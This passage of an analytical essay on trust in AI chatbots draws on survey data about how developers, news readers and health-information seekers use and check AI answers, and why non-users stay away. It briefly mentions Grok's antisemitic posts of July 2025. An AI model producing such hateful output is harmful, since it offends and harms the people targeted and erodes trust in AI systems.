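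The answers to the 2026 trust question suggest that being able to check the output and low stakes also help to explain the pattern. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 67% of people who develop with AI use it to write code in areas they know well and 61% use it to find bugs. Only 20% use it to deploy, operate or repair systems that customers depend on. Developers seem to use AI most where they can recognise a mistake or where a mistake would do little damage.

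Pressure to use AI at work is harder to establish. Gottfried and colleagues found that 38% of employed Americans use chatbots for work tasks, but that figure doesn't show how many would have chosen to. Stack Overflow reports that 79% of developers who are learning something new want better AI skills, and comments that everybody is being told to adopt AI or be left behind. The comment is plausible, but developers can want AI skills without being ordered to use AI. To measure pressure, a survey would have to ask people whether their employer requires or rewards AI use, then compare the trust of those who say yes with that of people who are free to decide.

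### What people do with the answers

Yun and Bickmore (2025) surveyed 297 people, recruited through the online research platform Prolific, about where they looked for health information. Only 63 had used chatbots for it. Of those, 12 cross-checked what the chatbot told them and 30 followed its advice. If both answers refer to the same advice, at least 18 people followed it without cross-checking it.

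Sixty-three people are too few for a precise estimate. Even if they were a random sample of chatbot users, the true share who cross-check could be anywhere from about 11% to 30%, and the share who follow the advice from about 36% to 60%. People who do paid surveys online are not a random sample, which adds uncertainty.

Chatbot users were less likely to check what they read, and less likely to act on it, than users of search engines, health websites, forums and social media. The low rate of checking alone doesn't show that chatbot users were more gullible. Some may have ignored answers that they would have needed to verify before acting on them.

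Most employees use AI regularly but admit they don't fact-check its results before using them, according to a Euronews account of the Melbourne and KPMG study (Desmarais, 2025). Developers describe more careful habits. In a February 2026 survey of almost 900 people, which Stack Overflow designed with OpenAI, 64% used AI to learn but only 1% relied on AI alone. More than half combined it with technical documentation, though not necessarily to check its answers, since a developer may read the documentation for one problem and ask AI about another.

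In Stack Overflow's 2026 survey, 16% of respondents said they visited the site more often to see where an AI answer came from, while 64% said they visited less often for simple questions. The company sells its data to AI developers and has an interest in showing that people still need its site, but the 64% figure does little to show this.

The Reuters Institute asked people in 27 markets how often they clicked through to the original news story. Of all respondents, 4% said they always or often did so from a chatbot, compared with 19% from search. But only 9% of people in those markets used chatbots for news, so the 4% is about half of those users. That share is surprisingly high, given the evidence that people almost never open the links in Google's AI Overviews. The two products differ, and people may also overestimate how often they click.

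Among those who did click, chatbot users were less likely than search users to want more detail (51% against 59%) and more likely to want to verify the news or learn about its source. Of all chatbot news users, 33% also asked the chatbot whether a source was reliable. This is a weak check, because the chatbot may be wrong about both the news and the source.

### False answers and other reasons for distrust

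Pew asked 2,502 Americans who don't use chatbots how far each of five reasons explained this. People could give more than one.

| Reason for not using chatbots | Major reason | Minor reason |
|---|---|---|
| Not interested | 60% | 23% |
| Concerned about personal information | 54% | 24% |
| Do not trust them to be accurate | 45% | 30% |
| Do not know how to use them | 29% | 26% |
| Others would judge them | 3% | 11% |

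About half of American adults don't use chatbots, and roughly 23% of all adults cite doubts about accuracy as a major reason they don't. More accurate answers might not persuade many of them to start, because two thirds of non-users said they were not too likely or not at all likely to do so within a year, and most have reasons besides accuracy.

The list did not include offensive answers, threats to jobs or dislike of the companies, so it can't show how these compare with false answers. Stack Overflow came closer to this comparison in 2024, when it asked 33,701 people which ethical responsibilities of AI mattered most to them. The most common choice was the spread of misinformation (79%), followed by missing or wrong credit for sources (65%). Half chose biased results, and 34% chose the replacement of jobs.

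Those developers were far more concerned about false information than about job losses, perhaps because only 12% of respondents saw AI as a threat to their own job. Illustrators or translators might well rank the two concerns differently. Biased results are also only a rough proxy for offensive ones, since a summary can leave out one side of a dispute without insulting anyone.

In 2025, Stack Overflow asked developers why they would still turn to another person if AI could do most coding tasks. Three quarters said they would when they didn't trust AI's answers, 61.7% when they had ethical or security concerns about the code, and 61.3% when they wanted to understand the code fully, which would be a reason even if the AI never made a mistake.

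### Public incidents and the outlets that AI cites

These surveys are too far apart to measure the short-term effect of a public scandal. Pew conducted one survey 11 months before Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025 and the next seven months after them, and confidence in AI companies was 8% in both. So the posts do not seem to have done lasting damage to the industry's already poor reputation. Confidence could have dropped and recovered between the two surveys, though, and few respondents are likely to have had Grok in mind, since only 8% of American adults use it.

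Errors by AI could also damage trust in the organisations whose work it summarises. In the BBC's 2025 audience research, people who saw errors in AI news summaries blamed the news providers as well as the AI developers, even when the assistant had caused the mistake. People who blame an outlet in a survey may not read it less or believe it less a month later. To test whether trust falls, an experiment could show some people an accurate summary and others a false one under the same newspaper's name, then ask both groups about the newspaper's own articles.

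General trust in news fell to 37% in 2026, the lowest level since the Reuters Institute began measuring it in 2015, and it declined in 29 of the 48 markets. Mistakes in chatbots' summaries are unlikely to account for much of the decline, because only one person in ten gets news from chatbots each week, and Press Gazette's *News publishing trends for 2026* (2026) notes that this share is not rising in Britain or the United States.

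There is even less evidence on whether chatbots' mistakes have reduced trust in doctors. When people in Yun and Bickmore's survey checked health information from the internet, they most often asked a health professional (40 of 132). Only 5 of 214 used AI to check what they had found through search engines and health websites. People evidently still turned to professionals, but a single survey can't show whether trust in them has fallen.
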